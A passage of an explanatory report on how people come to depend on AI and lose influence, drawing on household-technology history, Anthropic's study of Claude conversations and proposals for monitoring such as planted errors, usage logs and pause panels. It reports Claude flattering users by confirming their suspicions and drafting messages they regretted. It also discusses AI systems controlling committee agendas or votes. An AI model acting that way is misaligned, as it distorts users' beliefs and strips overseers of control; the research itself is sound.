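The ratings are rough. In tests, over 95% of the model's ratings fell within one level of a person's rating, but on a four-level scale this counts "moderate" as agreeing with "severe". Small errors also matter because severe ratings are rare. At a rate of 1 in 1,300, the classifier would mark 1,000 conversations in 1.3 million as severe. If it wrongly gave that rating to one harmless conversation in every 2,000, about 650 of the 1,000 would be mistakes. Nobody has measured that error rate, so the example shows only how sensitive the figure is. The first filter, by contrast, lowered the count by discarding about a tenth of the conversations that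 should have stayed in.

Even a low rate can mean large numbers. Sharma and colleagues found severe potential for distorted beliefs in 0.076% of the conversations they sampled. At that rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day, the volume they assume, would have 76,000 such conversations a day, or almost 28 million a year. If each affected person had ten of them a year, about 2.8 million people would be affected.

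The calculation also assumes that other chatbots and their users behave like Claude and its users. About 40% of the Claude conversations were about software, where the potential for harm was very low. The potential was moderate or severe in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, and in about 5% of those about health or about society and culture. Most ChatGPT messages are personal, so if ChatGPT behaved like Claude, its overall rate would probably be higher.

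Signs of actual harm were rarer. In 0.048% of conversations (about 1 in 2,100), users seemed to have adopted false beliefs. Some had ended relationships or sent confrontational messages because of these beliefs, and most still held them. In 0.018% (about 1 in 5,600), users seemed to have acted against their own values. Many had sent a partner or relative a message that Claude had drafted and then regretted it, with some writing "It wasn't me." The true rates are probably higher, because people who regret a message may not go back and tell the chatbot.

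### Who was most at risk

Claude rarely pushed people into any of this. Users asked it what to do, whether they were in the right or what another person was thinking, and usually accepted the answer. When users' beliefs became distorted, Claude had mostly agreed with what they already suspected, sometimes with the word "CONFIRMED", and seldom invented something false. In one group of conversations, it wrote users' romantic messages in full and told them how many hours to wait before sending them.

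Sharma and colleagues also rated four "amplifying factors", which they expected to make disempowerment more likely but did not count as disempowerment itself. The most common severe factor was vulnerability, such as an acute crisis, in about 1 in 300 conversations, followed by emotional attachment to the assistant (1 in 1,200), reliance or dependency (1 in 2,500), and treating the assistant as an authority over oneself (1 in 3,900). Dependent users asked things like "should I shower or eat first". About a quarter of conversations with at least moderate dependency came from people who had lost their other support.

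The stronger each factor was, the more often the conversation also had disempowerment potential. Some of this link may come from the method, because the same model rated both from the same transcript. A user who writes "tell me what to do" could raise the ratings for both authority and distorted action. The classifier also made some mistakes, such as marking users who had ordered Claude to call them "Master" as people who submitted to Claude.

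Judging from single conversations, dependency cannot explain most of the problem. About 3,850 conversations had moderate or severe dependency, while 13,172 had moderate or severe potential for distorted action. Even if the second group included every conversation in the first, more than 70% of it would show no such dependency. People who could easily manage without an assistant can still let it write a message they should have written themselves.

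### A rise in 2025, and better ratings

Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations for only a limited time, so the researchers studied the trend in more than 500,000 conversations that users rated with a thumbs up or down. Between late 2024 and late 2025, the share with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment increased, most sharply around June 2025, though it stayed below 10%.

The rise roughly coincided with the release of Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, but it took several months, so the models are unlikely to be the whole cause. Conversations about personal matters became more common over the year, but the rates also rose within those topics. Users may also have become more willing to discuss their troubles. Or people may have sent in fewer complaints as Claude made fewer basic mistakes, which would make personal conversations a larger share of what remained. The data cannot separate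 these explanations or show whether unrated conversations changed in the same way.

Users gave a thumbs up to conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment more often than average. Approval fell below average when users seemed to have acted against their own values, but stayed above average when they seemed to have adopted a false belief, presumably because they did not know it was false. A person can therefore understand a situation less well while feeling more capable, as most participants in the Google-funded interviews did.

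These ratings matter because AI companies use people's preferences in training. Sharma and colleagues tested one of Anthropic's preference models, which predict how much people will like an answer, on 360 invented prompts designed to encourage an assistant to take over. Using the model to choose answers did not much change how often they were disempowering. So the model was not causing the problem on these prompts, but training with it would not have solved it either.

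### Forgetting how to steer by the stars

Sharma and colleagues count the loss of a skill as disempowerment only if the skill was integral to seeing the world accurately, judging by one's own values or acting on them. Their example of a loss that doesn't qualify is a person who can no longer navigate by the stars but has GPS. With GPS, a sailor still knows where her ship is and can take it where she likes.

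This seems right while the GPS works, but not if it fails 300 miles from land. The sailor would then not know her position and could not act on her wish to go home, although her skills would be the same as the day before. Star navigation would turn out to be integral. Because the definition concerns what happens to a person and not what she is capable of, it does not capture the risk she was running until something goes wrong. The seriousness of that risk depends on her alternatives, and a spare receiver or a crewmate with a sextant would remove much of it.

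A false GPS signal could be worse than none. When the screen goes dark, the sailor at least knows that she has a problem. If someone transmits signals that place her ship 20 miles east of where it really is, she may need to find her position by the stars to discover the error, but she has lost that skill by relying on GPS.

This gives a better test of which skills people can safely lose. Someone who relies on a spellchecker can look a word up in a dictionary. Someone who always asks an assistant whether a friend's message was hostile may get worse at reading friends, and then have no good way to tell when the assistant is wrong. In the Claude study, distorted beliefs were most often about what other people were thinking. Something similar could happen to citizens collectively. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes a hypothetical future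 in which democracy keeps its form for decades while its decisions become too complex for people to understand. Citizens who could not follow a decision would have difficulty contesting it.

Dependence, deskilling and the two kinds of disempowerment can each occur without the others.

| Case | Dependence | Deskilling | Situational disempowerment | Loss of influence over institutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
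| A family has a refrigerator | Yes | Perhaps, if nobody can preserve food | No | No |
| A sailor far from land has only GPS, and it works | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Someone sends one AI-drafted message and regrets it | No | No | Yes | No |
| Employers stop needing a clerk who has never used AI | No | No | No | Yes |

### What a single conversation cannot reveal

Suppose that in January Mr Brennan asks an assistant to improve an email to his brother about their mother's care. The assistant suggests a firmer tone and he accepts it. By December he has done this 40 times, and the brothers hardly speak. A classifier that rated each conversation separately might find mild disempowerment or none. It would not detect that the same man kept coming back, and it would miss the times he used another company's assistant.

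Even the full set of 40 transcripts could not show whether Mr Brennan would have written angrier emails alone, in which case the assistant helped, or whether he wanted the distance from his brother and is content with it. To find out, researchers would have to ask him, or compare people who received this kind of help with similar people who did not. Sharma and colleagues recommend interviews, studies of repeated conversations and randomised trials for these reasons. They have also published their rating instructions so that others can use them to assess other assistants, though few people outside the AI companies have the conversations needed to do so.

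Transcripts are even less useful for detecting gradual disempowerment, because Mr Brennan's emails don't show what a government or an employer needs from him. Anthropic acknowledges that its safeguards work mainly on individual exchanges, so they could also miss personal disempowerment when the pattern takes a year to form, as it did with Mr Brennan.

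## Which stages can be seen early

A pattern like Mr Brennan's takes months to form, so detecting growing dependence on AI early requires knowing which changes come first. A sign is early if it appears before stopping has become hard. Sales and user numbers are the easiest signs to collect, but older technologies suggest that they are a poor guide to what will follow. Researchers learn more by finding out which older methods people have given up. The strongest evidence comes from other people's expectations and from alternatives that disappear, but most of it is found outside the home and much of it comes late.

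### How long the early period lasts

A British family that bought a freezer in 1974 could still go back to the local shops, but by 2000 most families could not easily do this. Ruth had little more than a year before she began to miss dinners because her friends had phones. The early period can also end at different times for people in the same city. By 2014, 91% of Thai households had a refrigerator, according to Rinkinen and colleagues, but Muk and Pon in Bangkok needed only a small one because they could buy cooked meals nearby. If the street markets had closed, they would have needed a larger one, regardless of their opinion of refrigerators.

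The table compares the four processes of domestication and adds a fifth change, the loss of alternatives outside the home.

| Process | Trace it leaves | When the trace appears | Who can see it | Freezer | Telephone | Smart speaker | Chat assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appropriation | A purchase, gift or new account | At the start | The seller, and usually the household | A purchase, sometimes from a shop that also sold frozen food | A subscription or a handset | A purchase or a present | A private sign-up, or a new feature in existing software |
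| Objectification | A place in the home or on a screen | Within days, though it can change years later | Visitors can see an object, but often only the user sees a screen | Floor space in the home | A fixed spot for the landline, a pocket for the mobile | A spot in a shared room | An icon, a search bar or a stock of prompts |
| Incorporation | Regular times of use, and older methods that fall out of use | Over weeks or years | The household, and any company that keeps logs | Bulk shopping and cooking ahead | Plans that friends settle on the way | Music and timers at regular hours | Homework in term time, drafting and personal advice |
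| Conversion | Talk, display and judgements of other people | At any time, sometimes before acquisition | Friends, colleagues and strangers | Owners defended it as thrifty, later as convenient | Friends came to expect an answer | Guests played a song-guessing game | Users showed it off on forums and hid it at work |
| Loss of alternatives outside the home | Fewer shops, services or people that serve non-users | Usually years after many people have adopted | Businesses, public bodies and non-users | Local shops closed, and bulk packs were often cheapest | Companies removed pay phones | Little sign of any loss | Little evidence so far, though websites may lose visitors |

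Households do not go through these rows in order. Peil and Röser point out that use can settle down for years and then change quickly again, so a household that shows no signs of dependence one year may show them the next. Among the German couples they studied, keeping the computer in a separate room worked while both partners went online only a few times a week. Arguments began when one partner, usually the man, used it far more than the other. These arguments came before the couples moved the computer, so they were an earlier sign of a changing routine, and one that an inventory of devices would miss.

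### Sales figures

Ownership of freezers, smart speakers and farm telephones was easy to count, but it would not have helped anyone predict what happened to them next. Freezers were about as common in British homes in the later 1970s as smart speakers were in American homes by 2018, but only freezers became indispensable. Farm telephones had spread further than either when their long decline began.

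What people do with a device soon after they buy it can also be misleading. Haddon (2011), who was studying home computers in Britain in the 1980s, recalls that buyers and sellers struggled to find convincing uses for them. People could keep household accounts or draw up a family tree, but they mostly played games, partly because printers were expensive. Word processing took about a decade to overtake games. The computer became more central to home life only from the mid-1990s, with better sound and then the Internet. A researcher who visited these homes in 1984 might have concluded that the computer was just a toy, and that conclusion would have seemed correct for ten years.

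Ownership figures are still useful when they are low. If few people own a technology, most of a society cannot be under pressure to adopt it, although it may already be hard to refuse in one circle of friends or one workplace. High ownership makes widespread pressure possible but does not show that it exists.

With chat assistants, even acquisition can be hard to see, because people can sign up privately or receive one in an update.

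### What people stop doing

People use smart speakers for a few small tasks and chat assistants for many, including homework and coping with grief. The range of uses is a better guide to dependence than ownership, because someone who uses a tool throughout the day has more to rearrange if it disappears. But a narrow use can also matter a great deal. The Brennans need their assistant for only two minutes a day, to deal with the school's notices. Haddon listed satellite navigation among the services that had only a niche role in some people's lives, but a driver who uses it for a few hours a month may still stop learning routes.

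Dropping the older way of doing something is a stronger sign of dependence. Adam still had his light switches after he began to say "good night house", and farm families with telephones still wrote letters and drove to see their neighbours, so both could have given up the new technology fairly easily. Ruth's friends, by contrast, no longer chose a restaurant on Wednesdays, and American families who bought washing machines no longer sent out their laundry.

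Dropping an old method is an early sign only while people can still return to it. A family that stopped bottling beans in 1975 could start again the next summer, as long as somebody remembered how. Once nobody does, or the garden has gone, the newer technology is harder to give up. People seldom notice the last time they do something, so researchers usually have to ask about it years later. In Rinkinen and colleagues' study, for example, Ms Nat, in Bangkok, recalled picking food from the garden without having to plan ahead.

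By this test, chat assistants are further along than smart speakers. Angela took her troubles to a chatbot instead of her best friend, and Travis used one to do a simple sum. But these are two individual cases, and Travis could still add without it. The test is also based on a handful of technologies whose outcomes were already known. None of the household researchers recorded which methods people had dropped and then waited to see who became dependent.

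### Signs outside the home

Ling's *The mobile phone (and texts) as a taken for granted mediation* describes how social pressure to have a mobile phone developed as more people got one. This pressure could not have come much sooner, because people don't expect each other to be reachable by mobile phone when hardly anyone has one.

Treating such changes as signs risks circular reasoning, because lost alternatives and other people's expectations are part of the definition of dependence. If a town's last pay phone has gone, people without a mobile phone are already worse off, so its removal is evidence of dependence rather than a forecast of it. A useful warning sign has to show that such a change is beginning.

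Some of these beginnings are visible quite early. A trade analyst could see supermarkets responding to the freezer centres in 1973, well before the old food supply became hard to use. Ruth's friends complained for some months before they started forgetting to tell her about dinner. The loss itself usually comes late, but people in the trade, or friends who have begun to complain, may see it coming. The claim that signs outside the home come late is therefore too strong.

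Researchers can also find some evidence of these changes inside the home if they ask where things come from. Rinkinen and colleagues found eggs in Mai's fridge in Bangkok and in Duc's in Hanoi. Mai's came in packs from a nearby supermarket. Duc had a crate of unpackaged eggs that had come by bus from his home village. An inventory of the two fridges would not have shown that Duc still had a source of food outside the supermarkets.

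### What software hides and what it records

A visitor can see a freezer or a desktop computer, but a parent across the room cannot tell whether a child is writing to a friend or a chatbot. It is equally hard to see when someone stops using an AI assistant, because no unused machine is left in a cupboard.

Software leaves a much better record of routines. A log records the time and wording of every request, so researchers could see that students used ChatGPT less during the holidays. They can also use old logs to answer questions that nobody thought to ask at the time.

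But a log normally begins when a person starts using the product, so it doesn't record what they did before. If the Brennans' daughter asks an assistant thirty chemistry questions in March, the log will not show that she took such questions to her father the year before. If she stops in April, she may have gone back to him or moved to a rival assistant, and the log will not show which. Logs are therefore best for detecting incorporation and much weaker for detecting lost alternatives and other people's expectations.

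### When something breaks

Star and Ruhleder (1996), in *Steps Toward an Ecology of Infrastructure*, explain why people overlook the systems they depend on. They argue that whether something is infrastructure depends on what a person is doing. Water pipes are infrastructure to a cook making dinner, but not to the plumber working on them. They also note that people usually don't notice working infrastructure until it breaks, such as when a bridge washes out or the power fails. The telephone fire in New York fits this description.

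In the review *The Politics and Poetics of Infrastructure*, Larkin (2013) calls this "a partial truth" and "flatly untenable" as a general description. People in a Mumbai slum knew the two water pipes by the names of the political parties behind them. People in rural Zanzibar knew how much electricity each of their appliances used. Governments have also built roads and launched satellites partly so that citizens would notice them.

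The two positions are compatible if different people notice at different times. Star and Ruhleder also wrote that outsiders have to learn about infrastructure, while members of a group take it for granted. Ruth missed dinner, so she understood how much her friends relied on their phones before they did. People without a technology may therefore notice the pressure to have it earlier than its users, who can overlook that pressure until something fails.

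A serious breakdown can reveal dependence only after it has formed. Small failures can be more useful. If a family's speaker stops working and nobody gets round to fixing it for a month, they were probably not dependent on it. If an assistant is down for an afternoon and a whole office goes home, the employer has evidence of dependence while there may still be time to act on it.

### The Collingridge dilemma

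In 1980 David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology, set out the general problem, now called the Collingridge dilemma. Early on, when people can still control a technology, they know too little about its harmful effects to justify doing so. By the time the effects are clear, control has become "costly and slow". For example, a family in 1965 had no way of knowing that frozen food would fill the shops, and by 2000 no family could reverse that change.

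*Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, argues that history refutes the extreme version of the dilemma, in which control is impossible. For example, regulators began to clean up cars even after millions of polluting ones were on the roads. Control has worked best where the way a technology causes harm was already familiar, even if the technology was new. It has been harder where harm depends on how people respond, which is more likely with general tools such as smartphones. The article also describes artificial intelligence as a label for many different activities, so rules aimed at the label can miss the real risks. Dependence on AI involves both difficulties, so the past successes are less encouraging for it.

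Collingridge himself proposed remedies for the dilemma, but Genus and Stirling (2018), in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, complain that later writers cite the dilemma and neglect the remedies. Collingridge recommended keeping several options open, preferring choices with low fixed costs, and continuing to monitor a technology after it has become entrenched. These measures were meant to limit what he called the control cost, the cost of correcting a mistaken decision.

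Suppose the Brennans' school had considered keeping its paper notices for one more year, at a cost of £500. If it dropped them and later had to bring them back, it would pay £3,000. Keeping them would be worth the money if the chance of needing them was greater than one in six. This counts only the school's own costs. Families who missed notices in the meantime would also be worse off, so keeping the paper would make sense at somewhat lower odds.

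The example depends on a school having the power to decide. Nobody was in charge of Ruth's friends, and no authority could sensibly have ordered them to choose restaurants on Wednesdays. *Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience* (2010) questions three assumptions behind the dilemma, about timing, knowledge and who has the power to act. The assumption about power looks the weakest in the household cases. Genus and Stirling criticise Collingridge for giving little guidance on who counts as affected by a technology, or how those people could gain a real say.

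Forecasts can also help to create the dependence they predict. Collingridge saw this in energy planning, where planners who expected demand to grow built more supply, which consumers then used. Similarly, a school that expects every pupil to have an AI assistant may set homework that is hard to do without one, which would help make its forecast come true.

Researchers can learn something between the two ends of the dilemma, when people have begun to argue about a technology but few have organised their lives around it. *Ethics from Within* (2019) describes how people worked out new meanings of privacy in online discussions of Google Glass, a pair of computer glasses. It presents the study of such discussions as a modest kind of anticipation. But Google Glass never became a common household device, so researchers could not check the discussions against the effects of widespread use. The discussions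 also show that people's values can change along with a technology. A degree of dependence that worries people today may seem ordinary to them in ten years, which would make it harder to notice but no safer.

### Learning from devices that stalled

Most studies of household technologies look at ones that succeeded, which can make almost any early sign look reliable. Suppose 100 new devices entered homes, 10 became indispensable, and all 10 were in daily use after two years. A researcher who studied only those 10 would conclude that daily use is an excellent warning sign. But if 45 of the other 90 were also in daily use at that point, only 10 of the 55 devices that showed the sign, or 18%, became indispensable.

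Now suppose that owners had dropped an older method for 8 of the 10 successful devices and for 8 of the 90 others. This sign is much more useful, because half of the 16 devices that showed it became indispensable. It looks worse to someone who studies only the successes, because it misses two of them. These figures are invented, but the same problem affects Ling's four conditions, which came from comparing three successes. Working out how often a sign gives a false alarm requires studying the failures as well.

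Some of the missing cases are technologies that stalled, such as the Worm Community System, the software that Star and Ruhleder studied. Its designers wanted it to become the main way for about 1,400 biologists in some 120 laboratories to share their work on a tiny worm. Star and Ruhleder, who belonged to the project team, interviewed and observed more than 100 of the biologists. Most said they liked the system, but most had not signed on. Even the laboratories that had tried it most actively had only one or two regular users each. Many biologists turned to the early World Wide Web instead. Satisfaction, which companies often measure, would have falsely suggested growing dependence.

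The farm telephone and the smart speaker both became common while people kept their older methods. These two cases and the biologists' software suggest that dropping older methods is a better sign of dependence than popularity or frequent use, but three cases are too few to show how much better.

A stalled technology may also recover, as the farm telephone and the home computer did, so it is hard to know when to call one a failure. The smart speaker could still change category if the new assistants come to play a larger role in people's homes. The record of failures is also uneven, because researchers rarely visit households to study devices that nobody wanted from the start.

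### Where AI differs

Freezers took about thirty years to reach nearly every British household. ChatGPT passed a billion weekly users within four years, largely because people already had the phones and computers they needed to use it. If a pupil lost the habit of planning essays within two years, a study with interviews two or three years apart, like the German one, could miss the whole early period. But fast adoption does not guarantee fast dependence, as the smart speaker shows. Schools and employers still need time to change their rules, close services and retrain staff, so there may be more time to detect dependence than the number of users suggests.

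AI is also more general than a freezer or a fixed telephone. This is partly a difference of degree, since computers, mobile phones and the Internet also had many uses, which Haddon gives as one reason they became central. But an assistant can also replace a method and its substitutes together, which seems newer. A family whose freezer breaks can shop more often or borrow space from a neighbour. If the Brennans' daughter cannot plan her essay without an assistant, she could ask her father, but he may now ask an assistant too. Generality also makes overall measures of dependence less useful, because an average that combines spelling corrections with advice about grief does not accurately describe dependence on AI for either.

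The third difference is that an assistant keeps changing after people adopt it, as the upgraded smart speakers did, whereas a freezer stays much the same, so findings about an assistant's use can go out of date. A researcher might find in March that a family uses its assistant only for recipes. By September the same assistant may be able to book the children's dentist appointments and answer the school's emails, and the family may have stopped doing both themselves without deciding to.

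## What monitoring could detect

A family that hands its dentist bookings and school emails to an AI assistant will appear in the provider's usage figures as slightly heavier users. The figures would look the same whether the parents had gained a free evening or no longer knew how to reach the school themselves. Researchers have proposed better measures, and some have begun to test them. For households, the most informative would probably be a panel study in which people regularly go without AI for a short time, as long as the researchers also count those who refuse. Even that study would miss most of the changes that determine how much influence people have over employers and governments.

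### Use that helps and use that harms

*A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment*, a forum post, objects that many proposals for tracking gradual disempowerment do not separate empowering uses of AI from disempowering ones. If everybody used AI to write code, programmers might have lost control of their work, or they might be building more. The post suggests supplementing adoption figures with evidence such as interviews and people's own reports of feeling disempowered. Researchers could also check whether people can predict what a system will do. An artist who can carry out a particular idea has more power over the result than one who types a prompt and picks from whatever comes back.

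Interviews can explain a figure that would otherwise mislead. Angela's messages would have looked like growing dependence on a chatbot, but she told researchers that she had already lost much of her other support. Self-reports are less reliable, because people cannot report what they have not noticed. The Montreal drivers who began using satellite navigation in more situations did not feel more dependent on it. Sharma and colleagues found that Claude users who seemed to have adopted a false belief rated those conversations higher than average.

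A mathematical measure would not rely on anyone's opinion, but existing ones have other faults. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) compares several. One, called empowerment, measures how much a person's actions can change what happens next. Someone with eight buttons that each reliably do something different has three bits of empowerment, because it takes three yes-or-no questions to pick out one button from eight. If all the buttons do the same thing, she has none. The paper objects that this measure ignores what the person wants. Someone whose eight buttons had no labels would also have three bits. The forum post gives a similar example, in which an AI hands a person a remote control for the universe without explaining the buttons.

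Another measure, called POWER, is the best result a person could achieve, averaged over many possible goals. It does not distinguish control from luck, so anyone who receives good things regardless of what they do gets a high score. Citizens who lived comfortably on payments from a government that no longer needed their taxes could therefore score well.

### Planting errors

The forum post's most practical suggestion is to plant mistakes in some of the AI output that human reviewers check and see whether they notice. Reviewers who approve everything, including the planted mistakes, are rubber-stamping the AI's decisions.

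An easier option is to count how often people overrule an AI system. In *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), an interview published by the American research organisation RAND, the policy researcher Benjamin Boudreaux lists this among the trends to watch, along with how much time people have to decide and how many tasks the AI handles. Many organisations could get the figure from their own records, but it is hard to interpret.

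Suppose Owen, who works for a local council, checks 1,000 AI-drafted letters a month. At first 100 of them contain a mistake, and he catches 80. A year later the AI has improved, only 20 letters contain a mistake, and he catches 16. He now corrects four-fifths fewer letters, though he is as careful as ever. The number would also have fallen if he had stopped reading closely. The council could tell the difference by planting mistakes, because it would know how many there were to find. It would need to plant many, because if Owen caught 16 out of 20, his true catch rate could be from about 56% to 94%.

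A reply to the post points out that planted errors mostly test for failures somebody expected. They can also miss failures that come from the institution. Owen might notice an error and say nothing because he fears being held liable, or he might report it to a manager who takes three months to act. A good test would therefore follow each planted error until somebody corrected it.

How carefully people check AI answers can also depend on details of the software. *Is That Clear?* (2026) describes an experiment in which people reviewed a mixture of correct and wrong AI answers. Those whose assistant had first asked them clarifying questions spent an average of 55 seconds reading an answer, compared with 81 seconds for the others, and they spent less time on the wrong answers as well as the right ones. If the council's software began to ask Owen such questions, he might check less thoroughly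 even though his skills and the AI's accuracy had not changed.

### RAND's model, applied to a committee

*A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency* (Moon and Boudreaux, 2026) uses social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups make decisions, to measure who has the power to decide. A coalition is decisive if its members can settle the outcome whenever they agree. It is minimal if losing any one member would end that power. The model's three metrics are the distribution of decisive coalitions, the size of the minimal ones, and their membership.

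Suppose a five-person committee at the Brennans' school chooses its suppliers by majority vote. Any three members can settle a decision, and there are ten ways to choose three people from five, so the committee has ten minimal coalitions. Moon and Boudreaux describe three ways people could lose power: they can lose their role in a decision, AI systems can gain a vote, or AI systems can control which options people see.

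| Who decides | Minimal coalitions | Size of each | Made up only of people | Made up only of AI systems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five people | 10 | 3 | 10 | 0 |
| Three people, after two lose their seats | 3 | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| Three people and two AI systems | 10 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Two people and three AI systems | 10 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Five people, choosing from an AI system's shortlist | 10 | 3 | 10 | 0 |
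| One AI system | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

In a five-member committee that decides by majority vote, there are ten minimal winning coalitions, each with three members. Giving two seats to AI systems does not change the number or size of these coalitions, but only one of them now consists entirely of people. With a third AI seat, people can no longer decide anything without an AI system's vote, and the AI systems can decide without any people. Counting seats can understate the change, because if two AI members run on the same model and always vote alike, they need only one person's vote to win.

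The shortlist is harder to detect. If an AI system reads 40 bids and shows the committee three, the voting figures are the same as before, although the members cannot choose the other 37. Boudreaux calls this agenda control and considers it the subtlest of the three routes, because people do not know about the options they never see. An auditor would have to treat the shortlisting as part of the decision. The school could then ask someone to read a random sample of the rejected bids.

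In the model's formal end state, a single minimal coalition is decisive for every choice, as in the last row of the table. Whether this is harmful depends on who belongs to the coalition. A jury that must reach a unanimous verdict also has only one minimal coalition, all twelve jurors, but they have not lost control to a machine. Boudreaux gives three reasons why people might be unable to recover from the harmful version. The AI systems would have to agree to give power back, people might have lost the skills to use it, and removing AI from so many decisions would be expensive.

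The metrics suit bodies with written rules, such as committees, courts and company boards. They are much harder to apply to Ruth's friends, who plan dinners without such rules. They could also miss influence through advice, because every seat would still belong to a person even if all five committee members privately asked the same assistant how to vote. Moon and Boudreaux recommend tracking coalitions over time, setting a minimum level of human participation for areas such as critical infrastructure, and testing whether organisations could restore human decision-making. In June 2026 Boudreaux said they were developing "agency audits" that governments and companies could apply to each new model.

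### A dashboard and a company's logs

A public website, *Tracking AI Influence*, gathers indicators of AI's role in the economy, culture and society, along with news about gradual disempowerment. It could show that AI was spreading into a new area, such as government decisions, and give researchers a record of changes over time. But as the forum post points out, AI's influence can grow without people's influence shrinking, so the site would also need indicators of what institutions still require from people.

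Logs of what people ask AI systems are far more detailed, but the companies own them. *Grounding AI Policy* (2024), by the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American advocacy group, described three ways to give outsiders access to this information. Users could donate their own data, companies could publish reports on how people use their products, or companies could share data directly with researchers. Anthropic (2026) describes a pilot of direct sharing, which the company believes led to the first independent studies that outsiders have published of an AI company's own usage data.

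Teams from Stanford, Oxford and METR each wrote questions, and Claude answered them for about 250,000 conversations per team from April and May 2026. The researchers received totals and short descriptions of groups of similar conversations, but never saw the conversations.

The Stanford team's full paper, *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale* (Shao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), found that 56% of assessable tasks were consequential, meaning that they affected other people, were hard to undo or could do serious damage. Anthropic's summary reports this as over half of Claude conversations, but about a third of the conversations contained no task to assess, so the share of all conversations is nearer 37%. In 72% of conversations the person led and Claude assisted. The main exceptions were jobs such as making slides, where Claude did most of the work in 59% of cases.

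People substantially reworked Claude's output in 60% of conversations about consequential tasks, but in only 52% of those with the highest stakes, such as legal filings, where they more often asked Claude to explain itself. Shao and colleagues interpret this in one place as closer scrutiny and in another as a possible weakening of oversight, and the totals are not enough to tell which is right.

A person can lead a conversation with Claude and still be unable to manage without its help. Mr Brennan is in charge each of the 40 times he asks for help with an email to his brother. Claude taught or explained something in 67% of the conversations in which people wanted to learn, but the logs do not record what they remembered a week later.

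The team had few ways of checking Claude's answers. For each question, they compared its judgements with their own on ten conversations from WildChat, a public collection. At first the two matched in only 56% of cases, so the researchers reworded the questions until Claude agreed with them every time. Because they had used the same conversations to improve the wording, this agreement is weak evidence of accuracy on new ones. *Clio* (2024) reports that the tool itself identified the topics of invented conversations with 94% accuracy, but a topic is easier to recognise than who is in control. In *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026), Anthropic warns that the tool tends to exaggerate problems and will find one in every conversation if the question requires it.

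Anthropic's contracts let the researchers publish findings the company might not like. But Anthropic chose teams it already knew, paid for the analysis, and withheld or edited some results that described how users got around its safeguards. Those results covered 3% to 4% of conversations in each study. Anthropic also excluded business customers. The Oxford and METR teams have so far reported only early results. Oxford found that people were more positive when Claude was warm, and METR found that newer models seemed to save programmers more time.

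The largest gap for detecting dependence is that each team studied a separate sample from a few weeks and followed nobody over time. Comparing such samples year by year would not show whether existing users had changed or different people had joined. Either could explain the modest rise in signs of dependency that Sharma and colleagues found during 2025.

Logs also leave out whatever people do without AI, as METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) acknowledges about its own staff's transcripts. *Offloading Score* (2026) tries to fill this gap by estimating the steps someone would have taken without AI, but it bases the estimate on a typical user. For the Brennans' daughter, it would estimate how a typical student plans an essay, which wouldn't show whether she can still plan one herself.

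### What people would need to be paid

The economists Erik Brynjolfsson and Avinash Collis ask people how much they would need to be paid to go without AI. They developed the method with Felix Eggers for free digital services, whose benefits hardly appear in GDP, and described it in a 2018 paper, *Using Massive Online Choice Experiments to Measure Changes in Well-being*. Their first estimate for generative AI, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The consumer surplus from AI* (2025), was that Americans gained $97 billion from it in 2024, beyond what they paid.

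In March 2026, Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (*What is Generative AI Worth?*, 2026) offered each of 1,908 American AI users one randomly chosen amount between $1 and $500 to give up all AI tools for a month, starting the next morning. Half would have accepted about $11. The average was much higher, at $124.50, because 12% refused even $500. The average counts each of these refusals as exactly $500, so they account for about $60 of it.

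The average had risen from $98 in July 2025. The paper gives two figures for the 2025 median, $3.40 and $2.27. Nguyen's *What is generative AI worth?* reports that individual valuations then fell slightly between March and July 2026, but user growth brought the total benefit to $183 billion a year.

The low median suggests that most American users did not depend heavily on AI that spring, or did not think they did. Nobody had to act on their answer, and a person who accepts $11 in a survey might find a month without AI harder than expected. The people who refused $500 are more interesting, but the survey cannot show why they refused. A programmer might be protecting a large gain, while somebody like Angela might have no one else to talk to. Each person saw only one amount, so about 270 people received the $500 offer, and about 33 refused it. With so few people, it would be cheap to interview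 each of them about their reasons.

The method also counts some of the harm from dependence as a benefit. Ruth pays £15 a month for a phone that gives her £5 worth of convenience and £20 worth of dinners she would otherwise miss. She would want £10 a month to give it up, and the method would record that £10 as a gain, although she was better off before her friends had phones. Economists could check for this by also asking what people would want if everyone they knew gave up AI for the same month. If Ruth's friends gave up their phones too, she would not need any payment, because the Wednesday planning would come back.

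### A panel that goes without AI

Researchers could use a household panel to test whether people can manage without AI, instead of asking them to guess. They would follow the same homes for several years and collect four kinds of evidence.

| Part of the study | What researchers would do | What it would show | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visits | Interview household members together and apart, twice a year | Older methods people have dropped, and disagreements about AI | Habits that nobody in the home has noticed |
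| Logs | Collect each person's use by task and time, with consent | Growing use and new routines | Tasks done without AI, and accounts people do not mention |
| Pause | Ask people to go two weeks without AI assistants | What they do instead, and which tasks they cannot finish | How they would adapt over a year |
| Unaided tests | Set similar short tasks every year, without AI | Changes in ability | Skills that nobody thought to test |

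Before the pause, each person would list the tasks they normally use AI for. Afterwards they would say whether they did each one themselves, asked another person, waited or gave up. The answers would show whether the Brennans' daughter only relied on AI for her essays or had come to depend on it. Researchers should choose the dates of each home's two-week pause at random, because a pause during exams would make pupils look more dependent than one in August. They should also exempt anything a person needs for health or safety, such as the speaker that Peter's elderly friend would use after a fall.

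Unaided tests need a baseline. The five-session study in *Tailored to you* (2026) measured over-reliance with a single test at the end, which asked people to list up to 20 uses for a paperclip. A single test can compare groups, but it can't show whether anyone has got worse. A panel would test people when they joined and again on the first and last days of each pause, since some, like Nadia, would do badly at first only because they were out of practice.

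The panel should also include people who do not use AI, because they may be the first to notice when an alternative disappears.

### Counting the people who refuse

Programmers in METR's study withheld the tasks they least wanted to do by hand, and people who rely most on AI at home could likewise decline to go without it. Suppose researchers invite 500 people to pause their use of AI, 400 (80%) accept, and 360 of those (90%) complete their usual tasks. The finding would probably be reported as 90% of people managing without AI, but that figure leaves out the 100 who declined.

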